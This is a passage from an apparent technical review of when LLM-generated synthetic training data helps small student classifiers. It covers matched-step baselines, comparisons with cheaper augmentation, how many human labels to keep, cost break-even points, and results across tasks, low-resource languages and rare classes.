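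One result suggests that choosing the generated notes better could help more than extra training. About 70% of the generated notes contained no identifiers, to match the share in the real notes. When Brundage used only generated notes with identifiers, aiming for three per real note, PetBERT missed an identifier in 3.09% of test notes. This was lower than any equal-step result, although PetBERT trained for at most about 2,500 steps. The figure apparently comes from a single run, so it needs repeating. F1 was highest, at 0.888, when none of the generated notes contained identifiers, but PetBERT then missed an identifier in 3.39% of test notes.

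Synthetic data can still help when it adds no extra training. In *Do Synthetic Brain MRIs Reliably Improve Tumour Classification?* (2026), student models trained on both real and generated scans matched or beat the accuracy of those trained only on real scans after the same number of steps. For the larger student, MobileViTV2, adding generated scans also made accuracy vary less between runs in all four comparisons, even though the model saw each real scan only half or a third as often.

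### Cheaper augmentation as a baseline

Word edits and back-translation also enlarge the training set, and they don't require a large language model. If they produce the same gain as model-generated text, the team doesn't need one.

Piedboeuf and Langlais (2024), in *On Evaluation Protocols for Data Augmentation in a Limited Data Scenario*, tested whether older augmentation methods do anything beyond lengthening training. Their student models started with about 10 or 20 labelled sentences in total. They trained the models until the validation score had not improved for 50 passes, much longer than in earlier studies. Longer training and better settings alone raised one earlier baseline, for voice commands, from 48.6 to 66.8.

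These are BERT's average scores on five tasks, including film reviews, types of question and voice commands:

| Added to the real sentences | 10 real | 20 real |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 51.1 | 56.6 |
| Copies of the same sentences | 51.0 | 57.6 |
| Random word edits | 50.9 | 57.8 |
| Back-translations | 48.8 | 57.4 |
| Paraphrases by GPT-3.5 | 51.7 | 55.9 |
| New sentences by GPT-3.5, from three examples | 60.7 | 61.5 |
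| New real sentences | 66.1 | 70.7 |

Copies, word edits and paraphrases added almost nothing once the student had trained enough. New sentences still added 9.6 points with 10 real sentences and 4.9 with 20. This is good evidence that generated text can help even a student that has trained enough, if the text has new content. These results also fit those for BERT-for-Patents, where rephrasings did no better than copies.

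The average doesn't show that new sentences lowered accuracy on irony, from 54.1 to 49.2 with 10 real tweets and from 61.9 to 53.6 with 20. Piedboeuf and Langlais found that GPT-3.5's ironic tweets didn't read like real ones. Kuo and colleagues had much better results on irony with the same generator, but they used 3,000 generated tweets and more real examples.

*LLMs vs Established Text Augmentation Techniques for Classification* (Cegin, Simko and Brusilovsky, 2024) reports the most extensive comparison, with 267,300 fine-tuning runs. It covers six English datasets, three student models from the BERT family, 5 to 100 seeds per label and up to 15 new examples per seed. The best method using a large model was paraphrasing by GPT-3.5 or Llama-3-8B. The best older method was contextual insertion, in which BERT suggests words to add to a sentence.

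When all of the student's weights were fine-tuned, paraphrasing and insertion did not differ significantly in roughly three-quarters of comparisons. Paraphrasing was more accurate in most of the rest. Its advantage was largest with 5 to 20 seeds per label, where it raised accuracy by 2% to 11% relative to insertion. With 30 or more seeds, the improvement was 0.5% to 4%. RoBERTa, usually the most accurate student, benefited least from paraphrasing, the more expensive method.

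Making 15 examples for each of 100 seeds per label cost about $5 with a large model and $0.30 with insertion. Cegin and colleagues conclude that the large model is worth its cost only when seeds are scarce. But a difference of less than $5 hardly matters to a team that pays people to label data, so the accuracy results are more useful than the prices. The large models only reworded the seeds, and Piedboeuf and Langlais found that new sentences work much better than paraphrases, so the comparison probably understates what a large model can add.

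Kua and Song (2026), in *Generative Data Augmentation Without External Data*, made a similar comparison for images. They trained four kinds of generator only on the student's real images, then added up to eight generated images per real one. The baseline added the same number of shifted, flipped or otherwise altered real images, which kept the number of training steps equal. These simple changes achieved most of the largest gains, as expected when the generator has no outside data.

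Kua and Song cite two studies in which real images retrieved from a generator's pretraining data matched or beat the images it produced. A team with access to a large collection of related text or images should therefore try searching it, which is cheaper, before generating anything.

### Testing on generated data

All these comparisons require real test examples, which many studies lack. *Clinical Communication Processing with Models Trained on LLM-Generated Synthetic Data* (Apartsin and Aperstein, 2026) surveys models that process healthcare messages, handovers and conversations. Apartsin and Aperstein found that most studies test on generated text, including almost all of their own 13 case studies. Real patient messages are private, and some of the tasks have no labelled collection.

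Scores from such tests can be very high. In one case study, GPT-4o generated 3,000 cases of patients writing to their clinic. A fine-tuned model with added safety rules sorted held-out cases by urgency with 99.7% accuracy. GPT-4o wrote both the training and test messages, so this accuracy may not carry over to messages from real patients.

A generated test can also make one kind of training data look more useful than it is. In another case study, GPT-4.1-mini wrote reports that ambulance crews might send ahead to a hospital, and the researchers added noise from simulated radio and speech recognition. Leaving the noisy reports out of training lowered macro F1 by 6.6 points for choosing a care area and 10.6 for choosing a specialist. The test reports were also generated, so training on noisy reports could help much less with real radio traffic.

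The clearest exception is a study of questions about medication, in which two reviewers labelled 5,000 real questions from online forums. GPT-4.1 wrote extra training examples of the rare critical questions, and the test questions were real. Fine-tuned BioBERT reached a macro F1 of 0.90, compared with 0.80 for a simpler model trained only on real questions. Because both the model and the training data differ, the comparison doesn't show how much the generated questions contributed. Measuring that would have required training BioBERT on the real questions alone.

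### The comparisons a credible claim needs

A study that credits generated text with a gain should include these comparisons:

| Comparison | What it tests |
|---|---|
| Real examples alone, with a well-chosen training length and learning rate | Whether the baseline was undertrained |
| Real examples repeated to the same size, or equal steps for all students | Whether the new text matters |
| The same number of word edits or back-translations | Whether a large generator is needed |
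| More real labels | How much better further labelling would be |
| Several generators, with the choice made on validation data | Whether one lucky result explains the gain |
| A real test set that the generator has never seen | Whether the gain carries over to real use |

Training every student for the same number of steps can also bias the comparison against the real data. A student with ten real examples may need only 200 steps, and training it for 4,000 could make it overfit, which would make the generated text look more useful than it is. It is better to give every student the same maximum number of steps, check validation scores at equal step intervals, and let each student stop at its best score. The patent study makes most of these comparisons, but it doesn't report what happens when the student with 165 unrepeated patents can train for more than 10 passes.

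Extra training is arguably a real benefit if practitioners wouldn't otherwise do it. A team that follows the standard practice of training for a few passes gets a better model after adding generated text, and may not care why. Choosing a longer training time also requires validation data, which a team with ten labels per class may not have. The ModernBERT results suggest that repeating the same examples isn't always a substitute for new text, because new text can let a student model train for longer without memorising those few examples.

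A team can get extra training without a generator by changing one setting or duplicating the training file. Unlike generated text, copies can't introduce wrong labels or unrealistic phrasing. If most of the gain comes from extra training, time spent improving prompts and filters is largely wasted.

Piedboeuf and Langlais also tested student models without validation data, the situation this reply concerns. With 10 or 20 real sentences and a training length picked at random between 50 and 150 passes, copying the real sentences raised the average score from 47.9 to 49.6, and adding new sentences by GPT-3.5 raised it to 57.2. With several hundred real sentences and only four to eight passes, copying raised the score from 75.8 to 78.6, and new sentences written from a task description alone raised it to 76.9. New sentences written from three examples lowered it to 71.6, mainly because of the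 irony tasks.

The improvement is therefore real, but it doesn't justify paying for a generator. The Welsh team could first train on its ten real requests per intent for several times as many steps, which takes a few minutes of computing, and then check whether adding generated requests still raises the score.

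## How far generated examples can replace human labels

A team that already pays annotators may want to know how much of their work a generator could do. It can find out by replacing human-labelled examples with generated ones while keeping the training set the same size. Ashok and May (2024) ran this test on eight datasets in *A Little Human Data Goes A Long Way*.

In four of the eight datasets (FEVER, SciFact, WANLI and FACTIFY), the student model reads a source text and decides whether it supports a claim. In the other four, it answers questions about a passage: stories in FairyTaleQA, emails and discussions in QAConv, mixed texts in CoQA, and cause-and-effect problems in ROPES. GPT-3.5 received three human examples and a real source text, and wrote a new claim with its label or a new question with its answer. When the prompt didn't specify a label, 90% of the claims GPT-3.5 wrote were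 true, compared with 33% to 60% in the original datasets, so each prompt specified the label.

The student was Llama 3.1 8B, and the test examples all came from the original datasets. These are the question-answering scores on BLEU, which measures how closely an answer's wording matches the reference answer:

| Dataset | All human | 50% generated | 90% generated | All generated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
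| CoQA | 47.9 | 38.7 | 44.5 | 18.2 |
| FairyTaleQA | 39.3 | 39.2 | 38.1 | 30.1 |
| QAConv | 35.1 | 33.1 | 34.8 | 30.2 |
| ROPES | 67.0 | 63.1 | 71.0 | 62.1 |

Replacing 90% of the human examples with generated ones lowered scores by at most 3.4 points, and the score on ROPES rose by four. Replacing the last 10% lowered scores by between 5 and 26 points. Fact-checking accuracy followed the same pattern on almost every dataset.

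Ashok and May then looked more closely at the end of the range, with 5,000 training examples and three runs. The average scores were:

| Dataset | 250 human | 125 human | None |
|---|---|---|---|
| CoQA | 30.3 | 38.4 | 19.1 |
| FairyTaleQA | 38.8 | 36.9 | 28.4 |
| QAConv | 37.2 | 37.4 | 35.2 |
| ROPES | 68.7 | 69.5 | 59.6 |

The student given 125 human examples beat the one given none in all twelve comparisons, but the size of the gain is much less certain. On CoQA, the student scored eight points higher with 125 human examples than with 250, which can only be noise. One possible cause is the learning rate for question answering, which the paper gives as 0.01. This is a hundred times the rate Zhu and colleagues used for the same model, and could easily make training unstable.

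CoQA's collapse may also be partly technical. The CoQA student trained only on generated data scored 52.8 on BERTScore, which compares meanings, while the equivalent students on the other three datasets scored at least 87. A gap that large suggests that many of the CoQA student's answers were empty or garbled.

### Other generators, languages and kinds of data

Scores also dropped when the last human examples were replaced in tests with GPT-4 or Claude 3.5 Sonnet as the generator, with Mistral 7B as the fine-tuned model, and with fine-tuned models of 1 to 30 billion parameters. The same drop appeared in Arabic, Georgian and Indonesian, though the share of generated examples at which scores fell sharply differed between languages. In sets of 3,000 examples, including 75 human ones was enough to help. In sets of 1,000, including 25 usually helped.

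Later studies found much the same with images. *Data-Centric Visual Development for Self-Driving Labs* (2025) trained a detector of air bubbles on 2,240 images. Accuracy hardly changed with up to 25% synthetic images and was still above 99% at 75%, but fell markedly at 100%. In *Metric-Guided Synthetic Image Data Rendering for Deep Learning compatible with Agentic AI* (2026), a model trained on 90 rendered images and 10 real ones did better than models trained on any of the large rendered sets. *DocDjinn* (2026) used 100 real document samples plus generated ones and reached 87% of the performance achieved by training on the full real dataset.

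Kamath and Vajjala (2025), in *Does Synthetic Data Help Named Entity Recognition for Low-Resource Languages?*, compared training on human-labelled data with training on generated data, without mixing the two. In some of the 11 languages they studied, 100 human-labelled examples produced a better model for finding names and places than thousands of examples from GPT-4.

Training on generated examples alone sometimes works about as well as training on human-labelled ones. On uncertain radiology findings, Shetty and colleagues' model scored 0.7564 with expert labels and 0.7561 with generated reports, though the reports were generated from seeds in the expert-labelled corpus. For programming problems, *Verification Limits Code LLM Training* (2025) found that verified generated solutions were competitive with human-written ones. A program can check code by running it, which isn't possible for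 most labels.

### When the test data come from elsewhere

A student might benefit from human examples only because they share quirks with the human test set. To check this, Ashok and May trained students on two of the fact-checking datasets and tested them on a third:

| Test dataset | All human | 25% generated | 50% | 75% | All generated |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| WANLI | 70.0 | 67.6 | 65.9 | 64.8 | 64.4 |
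| FEVER | 83.0 | 80.6 | 79.2 | 78.9 | 76.0 |
| SciFact | 71.8 | 69.8 | 69.8 | 66.4 | 64.4 |

Human examples still made better training data, by six to seven points overall, so shared quirks can't explain their whole advantage. But performance fell fairly steadily as generated examples replaced human ones, and the last few human examples had no special value. Their large effect in the main experiment therefore seems to depend on training and test data coming from the same source. A team that labels a sample of its own users' requests will probably benefit more than one that borrows a few hundred labels from another project.

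### Converting human examples into generated ones

To put a number on the value of human examples, Ashok and May trained students on generated sets of different sizes and fitted a curve to the scores:

score = a₀ + a₁ ln(x),

where x is the number of generated examples. They then added 200 human examples to a generated set, measured the new score y\*, and solved for the number of generated examples that would reach it:

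x\* = exp((y\* − a₀)/a₁).

Suppose a₀ is 55 and a₁ is 2, so a student trained on 3,000 generated examples scores 71.0. If adding 200 human examples raises the score to 74.8, x\* is exp(9.9), or about 19,900. The 200 human examples therefore improve the score as much as roughly 16,900 more generated examples would, or about 85 generated examples per human example.

The team repeated the calculation from several starting sizes on four datasets:

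| Dataset | Generated examples equal to 200 human ones (median) | Middle half of estimates | Per human example |
|---|---|---|---|
| FairyTaleQA | 36,901 | 15,129 to 813,135 | 185 |
| WANLI | 16,905 | 9,711 to 22,931 | 85 |
| ROPES | 6,006 | 3,623 to 21,944 | 30 |
| FEVER | 237 | −1,400 to 7,073 | 1.2 |

Because of the exponential, small changes in score change these figures a lot. Scores commonly differ by a point between runs. In the invented example, a score one point lower would give 45 generated examples per human-labelled one, and a score one point higher would give 149.

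The average estimate for FairyTaleQA is 281,951 generated examples, far more than any set in the experiment contained. The fitted curve also has no ceiling, so it predicts that enough generated examples will reach any score. If the true curve levels off below y\*, no number of generated examples will reach y\*. Ashok and May don't take the figure literally, and suggest that training on human examples may achieve scores that training on generated ones cannot.

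On FEVER, scores levelled off whether the team added human or generated examples, leaving little to gain at larger sizes. A negative estimate means that the student with 200 human examples scored below its starting point on the curve. From a starting size of 3,000, though, at least 2,000 generated examples were needed to match 200 human ones. The paper's summary is that a little human data is worth at least ten times as much generated data. That fits the medians for three datasets, but not the median for FEVER.

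GPT-3 first wrote WANLI's "human" examples, and crowd workers then revised and labelled them. Because a model did the initial writing in both sets, the rate of 85 to 1 mostly reflects the value of human selection, correction and labelling.

A generated example can be worth much less than a manually written one. In *AirQA* (2025), which covers questions about AI research papers, 400 manually written examples were worth about as much as 1,000 generated ones. Qwen2.5-32B produced the solutions for both sets, so only the questions differed.

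### The break-even price

If a human example costs h and a generated one costs g, then 200 human examples cost 200h and the K generated examples that match them cost Kg. Human examples are the better buy when

h/g < K/200.

On WANLI, human labels are worth paying for as long as one costs less than about 85 generated examples. Ashok and May reverse this condition, writing that human annotation is worthwhile if a generated example costs more than 73 times as much as a human one. Their median also gives a ratio of 85, not 73.

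*Human or Synthetic?* (Banerjee, Mendes and colleagues, 2026) estimates that a human-labelled example currently costs $1.30 and a generated one $0.0102 or $0.0194, depending on the task. At WANLI's rate, the break-even price of a human label would be $0.87 or $1.65 respectively, so human labels at $1.30 would be worth buying only for tasks where a generated example costs $0.0194.

About 99% of the money for generated examples went on a judge model that voted 32 times on each one. Writing the roughly 105,000 examples for the cheaper task cost about $16. Without the judge, a human label would have to cost less than 1.3 cents to break even, and no annotator works for that. The figures in *AirQA* also favour generation. A person took 60 times as long as the generator to produce an example (20 minutes against 20 seconds), but each human example was worth only 2.5 generated ones.

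On price alone, generating examples is usually better than paying for human labels, until more generated examples stop helping. Banerjee and colleagues show where that happens for preference data, in which each example pairs a better and a worse response to the same prompt. They trained three models of 7 to 8 billion parameters to give helpful answers or to summarise posts. For helpful answers, $1,000 buys 769 human examples or about 98,000 generated ones. At every budget up to $1,000 where they compared the two, generated data did at least as well as human data, but most of its benefit came from the first few hundred dollars.

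With $13,000 of human data, two of the three models beat their best results from generated data on helpfulness, but none did on summaries. One model's win rate on summaries even fell from 41% to 20% after training on 230 human examples, and didn't recover until the model was trained on about 6,000.

The scoring partly explains why human data looks weaker here. A judge model compared each of the student model's responses with a human-approved reference, and the score was the share of responses it rated better than the reference. A student that learned to write just like the references would score only about 50%, whereas matching the reference exactly earns the highest possible BLEU score.

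Banerjee and colleagues also found that mixing human and generated data did worse than the better single source in nearly every case. For these mixtures, they spent 95% to 99% of $13,000 on human data, which bought over 9,000 human examples. The result therefore doesn't contradict the benefit of 125 human examples among 5,000, and it leaves open whether a small, targeted human set would improve a generated one.

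### What the human examples add

Lack of variety doesn't explain why generated examples were less useful. In the fact-checking datasets, exact duplicates were rarer among generated claims than among human ones (5.5% against 20.3% on FEVER, and none against 9.9% on SciFact). In the question-answering datasets, generated examples had fewer duplicates than human ones on CoQA but more on FairyTaleQA and ROPES.

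Ashok and May also found that generated questions and answers were longer than human ones and shared more word sequences with the source text, which people rephrased more. A student model could answer many generated questions by matching words, and so learn less about answering questions worded differently from the text. The generator drew on all parts of a passage, while annotators mostly asked about its beginning, so the student can also learn from human examples where the answers to test questions tend to be.

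Answer length could explain some of the BLEU gap, because a student model that writes long answers loses points even when they are correct. It can't explain the gap in fact-checking, where the student outputs only a label.

None of this explains why so few human examples matter so much. The student may learn to tell human examples from generated ones. If short, loosely worded questions come with short answers in training, the student can apply that pattern to the human test questions, even if 97.5% of its training examples follow a different one. This would also explain why the effect disappeared on unfamiliar datasets, where the questions look different. Nobody has tested this explanation here, and Ashok and May found no clear pattern when they compared the errors of students trained only on human data with those of students trained only on generated data.

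Human labels may also be needed for rare classes. *Feeding LLM Annotations to BERT Classifiers at Your Own Risk* (2025) used real texts with model-generated labels. Classifiers trained on those labels stopped improving earlier than classifiers trained on human labels, and failed systematically on rare classes.

### Why other studies find a steady decline

Zhu and colleagues saw test loss rise as soon as they replaced 10% of the real examples with synthetic ones. Brundage found more notes with missed identifiers at every step of replacement. *Characterizing Model Behavior Under Synthetic Data Training* reports losses of 15% to 41% when half the data was synthetic.

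Some of the disagreement is about measurement, since small changes can show up in loss but not in accuracy. BLEU scores in the main experiment also jumped by up to eight points between neighbouring shares of generated examples, enough to hide a steady decline of two or three points. Accuracy on unfamiliar data did fall from the first quarter onwards.

Real source texts probably helped as well. Even the fully generated sets of Ashok and May contained real passages, so the student always trained on realistic input. The generated stories of Zhu and colleagues were not based on real texts. But their question-answering data did use real documents, and its loss still rose from the start, so the use of real text can't be the whole explanation.

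The size of the set matters most for a team with few labels. If every tenfold cut in the number of human examples lowers the score by three points, going from 5,000 to 500 has the same effect as going from 500 to 50, even though the first cut replaces 90% of the set and the second only another 9%. When scores are plotted against the generated share, this ordinary pattern of diminishing returns looks like a plateau followed by a sudden drop.

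The outcome then depends on how many human examples remain. A team that replaces 90% of its 200 examples keeps only 20, which is already too few. Brundage's training set had only 362 notes with identifiers, so replacing half left about 180, which may be why the harm appeared so early.

### Dividing a small annotation budget

A team with few human labels should keep them all and add generated examples. It still has to decide how many of the human labels to train on and how many to hold back for evaluation.

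Seeds don't need a separate share, because the same example can serve as a seed and as training data. Validation and test examples can't do either job. The following division is one reasonable choice for a task with ten classes. It rests on arithmetic, since none of these studies compared such divisions:

| Human labels | Training and seeds | Validation | Test | 95% margin on a score of 80% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
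| 100 | 100 | Rotating fifths of the training labels | None | About ±8 points |
| 500 | 300 | Rotating fifths of the training labels | 200 | ±5.5 points |
| 2,000 | 1,200 | 300 | 500 | ±3.5 points |

A tiny validation set is a poor use of labels. *LAMP* (2026) describes a method for adapting image classifiers. With a full validation set for choosing settings, the method gained five to seven points on satellite images, but with one validation image per class, it fell back on the default in 19 of 20 trials. *Weaker Than You Think* (2023) studied methods that train on noisy labels and use clean ones only for validation. On most datasets, training on the clean labels worked better once there were more than ten per class.

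After five-fold cross-validation, the team can train the final student on all the training labels. With only 100 labels, the team has only the validation score, which will be somewhat too high, so it should collect a separate test set before relying on the student.

Test sets are often too small. *Train After You Measure* (2026) sorted one user's emails by type and tested on about 135 of them. The baseline scored 73.3%, with a 95% interval from 65.3% to 80.1%, so the best fine-tuned model's lead of 3.4 points could easily be chance. The paper advises against trying fine-tuning again until every class has at least 15 training examples.

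The test examples should be a random sample of real use, so that the score measures performance on what users send. Human labels for training can be used where the generator is weakest, such as on rare classes or requests that several models label differently. WANLI suggests that annotators can also add a lot by correcting and labelling generated text, which may be quicker than writing examples from scratch.

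Some teams need only an overall figure, such as the share of messages that are complaints. *Fine-Tune, Then Rectify* (2025) uses some of the labels to fine-tune the model and the rest to correct its estimate. For example, a model might classify 12% of all messages as complaints. If it classifies 14% of a labelled sample as complaints where people found 11%, its estimate is three percentage points too high, and the corrected figure is 9%. The method sets the split by measuring how quickly the model improves with more labels.

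## Which tasks, languages and generators bring a gain

Pecher and colleagues compared Llama-3 70B with small student models trained on sentences it generated. The students could beat Llama-3 by 40 points at recognising intents in a low-resource language, but could also fall five points behind it at judging sentiment in English or German.

### Eleven languages and four tasks

Pecher and colleagues covered five low-resource languages (Azerbaijani, Romanian, Slovenian, Telugu and Welsh), four medium-resource ones (Hebrew, Indonesian, Swahili and Thai), and English and German. They used the same sentiment, topic and intent tasks as Anikina and colleagues, plus sarcasm in English. Llama-3 70B generated 200 examples per label, or 100 for sarcasm, and evaluated its own output. They trained on sets from 10 examples to all of them and ran each experiment 20 times.

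They used the generated examples in three ways: to fine-tune XLM-R, as examples in a smaller language model's prompt, and to fine-tune that smaller model. With Llama-3.1 8B as the smaller model, these are the average leads over Llama-3 70B, in percentage points of accuracy:

| Use of the generated examples | Low-resource languages | English and German |
|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning XLM-R | 13 | 5 to 6 |
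| Examples in the prompt of Llama-3.1 8B | 15 | 9 |
| Fine-tuning Llama-3.1 8B | 18 | 11 |

On average, fine-tuning on about 50 generated examples was enough to outperform the generator. In English and German, it took 100 to 150 to do so reliably.

Most of the students' 13-point lead comes from intent classification. On that task, they overtook Llama-3 70B with as few as 10 examples and finished up to 40 points ahead in low-resource languages and up to 30 in English and German. On topic classification, they gained at most about 5 points in low- and medium-resource languages and nothing in English and German. On sentiment, XLM-R needed all 400 examples to approach the generator in low-resource languages. The best low-resource gains on the three tasks were roughly 40, 5 and 0 points, which average 15, so intent classification could account for nearly all of the lead.

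Synthetic data can help with an unusual task even in English. On sarcasm detection, XLM-R beat the generator by 12 points of macro F1, though adding more examples made no noticeable difference.

With 400 examples, human-labelled data outperformed generated data by up to ten points in low- and medium-resource languages, but by at most five in English and German. Pecher and colleagues attribute this to a lack of variety in the generated text, and they didn't prompt for variety.

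Generated data also made training less reliable. XLM-R runs ended below chance more often with generated examples than with human ones. The model overfitted badly unless the team tuned its settings for each language and set size. Even with tuning, accuracy sometimes dropped when the set grew from 150 to 200 examples. It therefore makes sense to train several student models and expect some to fail.

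### The generator without its examples

Pecher and colleagues conclude that large models are better generators than classifiers. This could be true, because writing a typical request for a given intent may be easier than deciding which of ten intents someone else's request expresses. But the comparison favours the students, the models fine-tuned on the generated data.

When Llama-3 70B classified sentences, it had only a list of label names, such as "datetime convert" and "transport ticket". It did not have the explanation of each label or the ten human examples per label that it had when generating. The prompt for intents asked for the "topic" of the sentence.

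The results for Llama-3.1 8B suggest that examples in the prompt matter a lot. With generated examples, usually two per label, it beat Llama-3 70B by 15 points in low-resource languages. Human examples raised the lead to about 19 points. The examples are the most likely reason the smaller model did better. If the 70B model only matched the 8B model when given the same human examples, it would also beat the fine-tuned XLM-R, which led it by 13 points. Pecher and colleagues didn't test this.

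Testing models without examples can also hide the advantage of larger models. Pokharel, Bagheri Nezhad and colleagues (2025), in *The Impact of Model Scaling on Seen and Unseen Language Performance*, tested models on the same topic dataset in 204 languages. Without examples, models with 7 billion parameters did little better than models with 0.6 billion, but with two examples per topic, accuracy rose steadily with size. These models were older and much smaller than Llama-3 70B.

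The English results point to a weak prompt as well. *AfroBench* (Ojo, Ogundepo and colleagues, 2023), a benchmark since extended to newer models, reports that Llama 3.1 70B chose the right one of 40 intents for 84.5% of English requests, with no examples and the best of five prompts. Choosing among ten intents should be easier. But if Pecher and colleagues' students scored about 93 in English, as a similar student did for Anikina and colleagues, a 30-point lead would put Llama-3 70B near 63.

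Examples don't help every model equally. In classifying intents in African languages, five examples raised Gemma 2 27B's accuracy from 35.2 to 56.7, even though five examples can't cover 40 intents. GPT-4o's accuracy fell from 74.0 to 71.6, and Gemini 1.5 Pro's from 74.3 to 73.4. Llama-3 70B might well have gained from examples too, since it is an open model of about the same generation as Gemma 2.

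Pecher and colleagues show that a small student model can replace a large model prompted without examples, using much less GPU time. A full run took ten minutes with XLM-R, including training, and 15 hours with Llama-3 70B.

### Tasks on which people disagree

In *Synthetic Data Generation with Large Language Models for Text Classification*, Li, Zhu and colleagues (2023) proposed an early explanation for differences between tasks: generated data works less well when the labels are a matter of opinion. They had 54 crowd workers compare ten tasks in pairs and choose the more objective one. GPT-3.5 Turbo then wrote 3,000 texts per label, either without examples or with a few real examples from a tenth of the training set in each prompt.

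The team trained BERT on either real or generated texts, in sets of equal size, and tested it on real ones. These are the macro F1 scores, with the four tasks that the workers ranked as most objective at the top:

| Task | Real | Generated without examples | Generated with real examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| News topics | 95.3 | 89.3 | 91.5 |
| Relations between entities | 98.6 | 92.4 | 96.4 |
| Film reviews | 87.6 | 81.2 | 81.1 |
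| Spam messages | 97.2 | 93.8 | 94.3 |
| Emotions on Reddit | 93.7 | 72.7 | 81.9 |
| Irony in tweets | 72.2 | 63.4 | 81.5 |
| Emotions in tweets | 77.7 | 58.1 | 64.6 |
| Sarcastic headlines | 89.9 | 51.1 | 63.6 |
| Financial sentiment | 83.2 | 48.2 | 70.6 |
| Humour | 97.0 | 56.0 | 86.9 |

When the prompt contained no real examples, models trained on generated text scored an average of 5.5 points lower than models trained on real text on the four objective tasks, and 27.4 points lower on the six more subjective ones. With real examples in the prompt, the gaps shrank to 3.9 and 10.8 points. Real examples therefore remove much of the apparent effect of subjectivity.

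Subjectivity may not explain the rest, either. Crowd workers' agreement was barely above chance when they labelled samples of humour and sarcasm, yet BERT scored 97.0 on humour and 89.9 on sarcasm after training on real data. It probably learned cues other than how funny or sarcastic a text is. For example, the headlines come from selected news outlets, so a model could learn each outlet's style. GPT-3.5 wouldn't reproduce such cues without examples, and the gap would then come from an ordinary distribution shift.

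Li, Zhu and colleagues also found that, within most tasks, models trained on generated data did better on texts whose labels people agreed on. So did models trained on real data, though usually to a lesser degree.

Irony is an exception, since training on text generated from examples beat training on real text by nine points. Kuo and colleagues got a similar result with the same generator, but Piedboeuf and Langlais found that ironic tweets from that generator hurt performance. A task's subjectivity therefore doesn't reliably predict whether generated data will help.

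Newer generators seem to do better on such tasks. In Pecher and colleagues' sarcasm test, human labels beat Llama-3 70B's examples by at most four points, but that test used a different dataset and no more than 200 examples. In *One Model Is Not a Crowd*, the emotion classifier trained on generated comments did about as well as the one trained on human comments, and often better on the rarer emotions. All the test comments were human-written.

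### Languages the generator hardly knows

Llama-3 70B can write usable Welsh, but many languages are almost absent from the data that models train on. Sinanta, Al Kautsar and colleagues (2026), in *Text Generation in Low-Resource Languages Using Human-Curated Vocabularies*, tested Gemini 3.5 Flash, Claude Haiku 4.5 and GPT-5.4 Mini in six Southeast Asian languages. Two native speakers of each language rated fluency from 1 to 5. The team also counted the words that were missing from a dictionary of the language. With only a topic in the prompt, five of the languages scored as follows:

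| Language | Fluency of five-word sentences | Fluency of paragraphs | Words not in the dictionary |
|---|---|---|---|
| Indonesian | 4.99 | 4.76 | 2.8% |
| Vietnamese | 4.67 | 4.72 | 1.5% |
| Javanese | 3.96 | 4.39 | 25.2% |
| Minangkabau | 3.50 | 3.42 | 37.0% |
| Acehnese | 3.07 | 2.63 | 41.3% |

Sinanta and colleagues left out Llama 3.3 70B and Qwen2.5 72B because both models' output was much less fluent in a first check. Results from 2024 open models may therefore understate what current generators can do in these languages.

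Adding 300 dictionary words and three human-written texts to each prompt raised the fluency of short Minangkabau sentences from 3.50 to 4.32. The share of words outside the dictionary fell from 37.0% to 6.4%, partly because the prompts drew on the same dictionary. In Vietnamese, which the models already wrote well, the same method lowered the fluency of paragraphs from 4.72 to 3.54. The study didn't train student models on the generated text, so it isn't clear how fluent the text must be to train a classifier.

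Text can also be fluent but in the wrong language. For *Synthetic Voice Data for Automatic Speech Recognition in African Languages*, DeRenzi, Dixon and colleagues (2025) had speakers of ten African languages rate generated sentences from 1 to 7. At least one model averaged above 5 in eight of the languages, but no model's average reached 4 in Kanuri or Kinande.

Ten linguists then rated more Kanuri sentences. Seven rated GPT-4o the lowest of four models, but two gave it an average of at least 6.6. The lead reviewer found that GPT-4o had written good Hausa instead of Kanuri. Hausa is spoken in the same region and has many more speakers. After fine-tuning on 5,000 Kanuri-English sentence pairs, GPT-4o's average rating fell from 1.55 to 1.18. A team that can't read the language needs more than one speaker to check the output, and a judge model with the same weakness could miss the error.

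DeRenzi and colleagues used the generated text to train speech recognition in three of the languages that the models wrote well. A synthetic voice read each sentence aloud, so the sentence itself was the label. A clumsy sentence still gives a correct pair if the voice pronounces it properly. The gains were nevertheless small and uneven:

- In Chichewa, adding 68 hours of synthetic speech to 34 real hours lowered the word error rate from 35.4% to 33.4% on one test set and from 19.8% to 18.5% on another. Adding 136 hours instead raised the second figure to 21.2%.
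- In Dholuo, adding 19 synthetic hours to 19 real ones lowered the error rate from 30.7% to 28.8% on one test set but not on the other.
- In Hausa, 250 real and 250 synthetic hours gave an error rate of 22.9% on the main test set, close to the 22.5% from 500 real hours. But 250 real hours alone gave 23.0%, so the synthetic half contributed almost nothing there. It helped more on the two other test sets.

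A model may also be better at processing text in a rare language than at writing it. In *Ibom NLP* (2025), Gemini 2.0 Flash averaged 24.1 out of 100 when translating from English into four Nigerian minority languages, and 34.7 when translating into English. Scores for different target languages aren't strictly comparable. But if the difference is real, the advice to use large models as generators rather than classifiers could be wrong for the languages in which they perform worst.

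The student model also needs some prior ability in the language. Li, Zhao and Scarton (2025), in *It's All About In-Context Learning!*, fine-tuned models of 2 to 7 billion parameters on real topic labels in 20 languages. For languages in Latin, Arabic or Cyrillic script, average accuracy rose above 60%. In Santali, which has its own script, DeepSeek 7B stayed just below the 25% it would get by always choosing the most common topic. The model splits Santali text into single bytes, so it has almost no familiar units to learn from. Since real labels failed here, generated ones are unlikely to work. Prompting worked better. Adding one similar Santali sentence with its English translation, but no topic label, to the prompt raised the accuracy of Llama 3.2 by 36 points.

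### Rare classes

Adding generated text to a large real dataset usually changes little overall, but it can help the classes with few examples. Liu, Soni and Nguyen (2026), in *Systematic Evaluation of the Quality of Synthetic Clinical Notes Rephrased by LLMs*, trained a classifier to assign diagnosis codes to hospital notes, choosing from about 8,000 codes. They had Mistral 7B rephrase the notes in chunks of about 150 words and added the results to the real training set. The test notes were all real:

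| Measure | Real notes | Real and rephrased notes |
|---|---|---|
| Micro F1, all codes | 0.564 | 0.570 |
| Macro F1, all codes | 0.174 | 0.214 |
| Micro F1, rare codes | 0.036 | 0.104 |
| Macro F1, rare codes | 0.013 | 0.045 |

The rare codes are the 391 that occur only ten times in the dataset. Their micro F1 almost tripled, but only to 0.104, so the classifier still gets most of them wrong. Each rephrased note has the same codes as its original, so repeating the real notes might have produced some of the gain, and the experiment had no control for this.

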